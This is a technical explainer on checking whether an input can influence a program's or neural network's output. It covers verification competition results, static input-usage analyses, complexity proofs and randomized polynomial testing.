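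The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers have only two or three layers, but they were harder to verify than image classifiers about fifty times their size. VGG16 has more parameters than GPT-2 small, but its verification problems allow only small changes to pixels, in some cases to a single pixel. Proving that one pixel cannot change the class shows that the pixel has no influence, but only for small changes to one image. To show that an input has no influence at all, a solver has to cover the input's whole range and every combination of values of the other inputs.

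Some problems compare two runs of a network. The set for database and video-streaming networks includes checks that a larger input never gives a smaller output, and α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in that set. This year's version of the competition's standard format is the first that can express several runs of one network in a single problem. One of the new benchmarks appears, from its name, to test the same kind of property on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. Four tools found counterexamples for all 50 of its problems.

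A solver can also be wrong. In the main track, the organisers penalised NeuralSAT, which came fourth, for 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. They penalised α,β-CROWN for one such answer and the runner-up, Vibecheck, for none. Another entrant, SobolBox, reports some properties as proved because the outputs it has sampled stay within the limits. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. Like a series of test pairs with equal outputs, they don't prove that the property always holds.

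Ladner and colleagues add that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while the networks run with rounding. This matters particularly for proofs of exactly zero influence. A solver working with exact numbers would correctly find that x has no influence on 0.1·x + 0.2·x − 0.3·x, but the result computed with rounding varies with x. In practice, it is more useful to have the solver check whether the outputs can differ by more than a small tolerance.

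### Analyses that look for unused inputs

Sometimes the error in a program is that an input doesn't influence the output when it should. *An Abstract Interpretation Framework for Input Data Usage* (Urban and Müller, 2018) starts from a well-known case, in which a programming error left some data out of the analysis in an influential 2010 paper on public debt by the economists Reinhart and Rogoff. The program ran normally and gave a plausible result.

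Urban and Müller call an input unused if every outcome that is possible with one value of it is also possible with every other value, while the other inputs stay the same. Running forever counts as an outcome. For a program without randomness, "unused" therefore means "without influence". Their example decides whether a student has passed three subjects:

```
passed = True
if not english: english = False
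if not maths: passed = bonus
if not maths: passed = bonus
```

The second line should set passed to False, and the last line should test science. Because of these two mistakes, neither english nor science influences passed.

Compilers use a simple analysis that works backwards through a program and records which variables it may still need. This analysis rules out science as an influence because it never appears in the program, but it can't rule out english because the second line tests it. Urban and Müller's analysis also tracks whether the statements that a test controls change anything that matters later. The second line changes only english, which the program does not use again, so their analysis rules out english as well.

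A reachability search with data and control edges would also rule out both inputs. The new analysis is more precise with arrays. Suppose a program counts a student's failed exams but starts at the second grade by mistake. A graph with one node for the whole array has a path from the grades to the result. The analysis instead divides the array into segments as it processes the loop, and reports that the first grade is unused.

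If the program always finishes, every input that the analysis reports as unused really is unused. The analysis may miss other unused inputs because it relies on which variables appear in a formula, so it would treat y as used in z + y − y. It also overlooks the influence of an input that only determines whether a loop ends. A proposed fix is to treat every variable in a loop's condition as used, but this makes the analysis less precise.

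Mazzucato, Campion and Urban (2024), in *Quantitative Input Usage Static Analysis*, also estimate how much influence an input can have. They define two measures. "Outcomes" is the largest number of different outputs that we can get by changing one input while the others stay fixed, and "Range" is the largest gap between such outputs. An input without influence has an Outcomes value of 1 and a Range of 0. One of their examples is an alarm that rates the risk of an aircraft's landing from its angle and speed:

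| | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle −4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Angle 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Whether speed or angle matters more depends on whether we count the different ratings each input can produce or measure the largest difference between them. Changing the speed can give three different ratings, which differ by at most 2, while changing the angle gives only two, which can differ by 3.

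For larger programs, the analysis sorts the possible outputs into groups and works backwards to find which inputs could lead to each group. To measure the speed's influence here, it treats each rating as a group and finds which angles could lead to it, ignoring the speed. Ratings 0, 1 and 2 all require an angle of 1, so changing the speed might move the alarm between these three ratings. If no two groups shared an angle, changing the speed could not move the output from one group to another. That would prove that the speed has no influence only if each group contained a single output, because the speed could still change the output within a larger group.

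The results are upper limits, and they can be loose. When the angle could be any number from −4 to 4, the analysis gave both inputs a score of 3 on both measures. It could represent only convex sets, which have no gaps, so it could not exactly represent the high-risk angles, which lie at both ends of the range but not in the middle. After the researchers split the range at 0, the speed's score fell to 2.

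They also rebuilt part of the Reinhart and Rogoff calculation, which averaged each country's growth rates and then averaged the countries. Norway had only one observation, so that observation made up a quarter of the result. The analysis gave it a score of 10, and no other observation scored above 5. A reachability test would have shown only that every observation has a path to the result.

### The cost of an exact answer

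For programs with loops, no algorithm can always decide whether an input has influence. Take any program P that has no inputs, and follow it with one more line:

```
run(P)
result = x
```

Suppose a program takes an input x, runs another program P that doesn't use x, and then returns x. The input influences the result if P finishes, but not if P runs forever, because then there is no result. An algorithm that could always decide whether x has influence could therefore always decide whether P finishes, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

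Without loops, the problem is decidable but can still be hard. Let φ be a Boolean circuit, which combines true-or-false inputs with AND, OR and NOT, and add one more input z:

output = φ(x) AND z

When a circuit outputs φ(x) ∧ z, where φ is a Boolean formula and z is a separate input, the output equals z if x makes φ true and is false otherwise. So z influences the output exactly when φ is satisfiable. Deciding satisfiability is NP-complete, so deciding influence is NP-hard. The influence problem is also NP-complete, because we can check a proposed pair of settings that differ only in z by running the circuit twice, which puts the problem in NP. No known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, and none exists unless P = NP.

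The result carries over to ReLU networks because they can simulate circuits. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019) gives an example of translating a circuit into a network. If true is 1 and false is 0, then ReLU(u + v − 1) computes u AND v, 1 − ReLU(1 − u − v) computes u OR v, and 1 − u computes NOT u.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) covers real-valued inputs. Its "reachability" means that some permitted input gives a permitted output, not that a graph contains a path. The problem is in NP because we can guess which ReLUs are active and then solve the remaining linear constraints. The same argument applies to two copies of a network.

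Even one layer of ReLUs can be hard to analyse. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) considers whether a layer can give the same output for two different inputs. Deciding this is NP-complete even if each unit reads at most two inputs.

NP-completeness is a worst-case result, and solvers often do well on other cases. One benchmark in the 2026 competition consists of 100 logic formulas, each with up to 100 variables, written as ReLU networks. Four of the tools solved all 100.

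If a program uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication, a fast random test can check whether an input influences its output. The test runs the program with two random values of the input, x and x′, keeping the same random values r for the other inputs, and compares the outputs. If the input has influence, the difference f(x, r) − f(x′, r) is a polynomial that is not zero everywhere. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, if this polynomial has degree k and each variable is chosen at random from m numbers, the difference is zero with probability at most k/m. With a degree of 100 and a million numbers, one test misses the influence with probability at most 1 in 10,000, and two independent tests both miss it with probability at most 1 in 100 million. The program must use exact whole numbers so that rounding does not affect the comparison.

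In the running example, 3a − 2b is a polynomial of degree 1. If changing x1 does not change its value in one such test, the probability that we have missed an influence is at most one in a million. The test does not work for the 12-digit code, because a polynomial that is 1 at one of 10¹² numbers and 0 at all the others has a degree of almost 10¹², which makes the limit k/m useless. The test also does not apply to ReLU, which is not a polynomial because it is zero on only half of the number line, and a polynomial that is zero on half of the line is zero everywhere.
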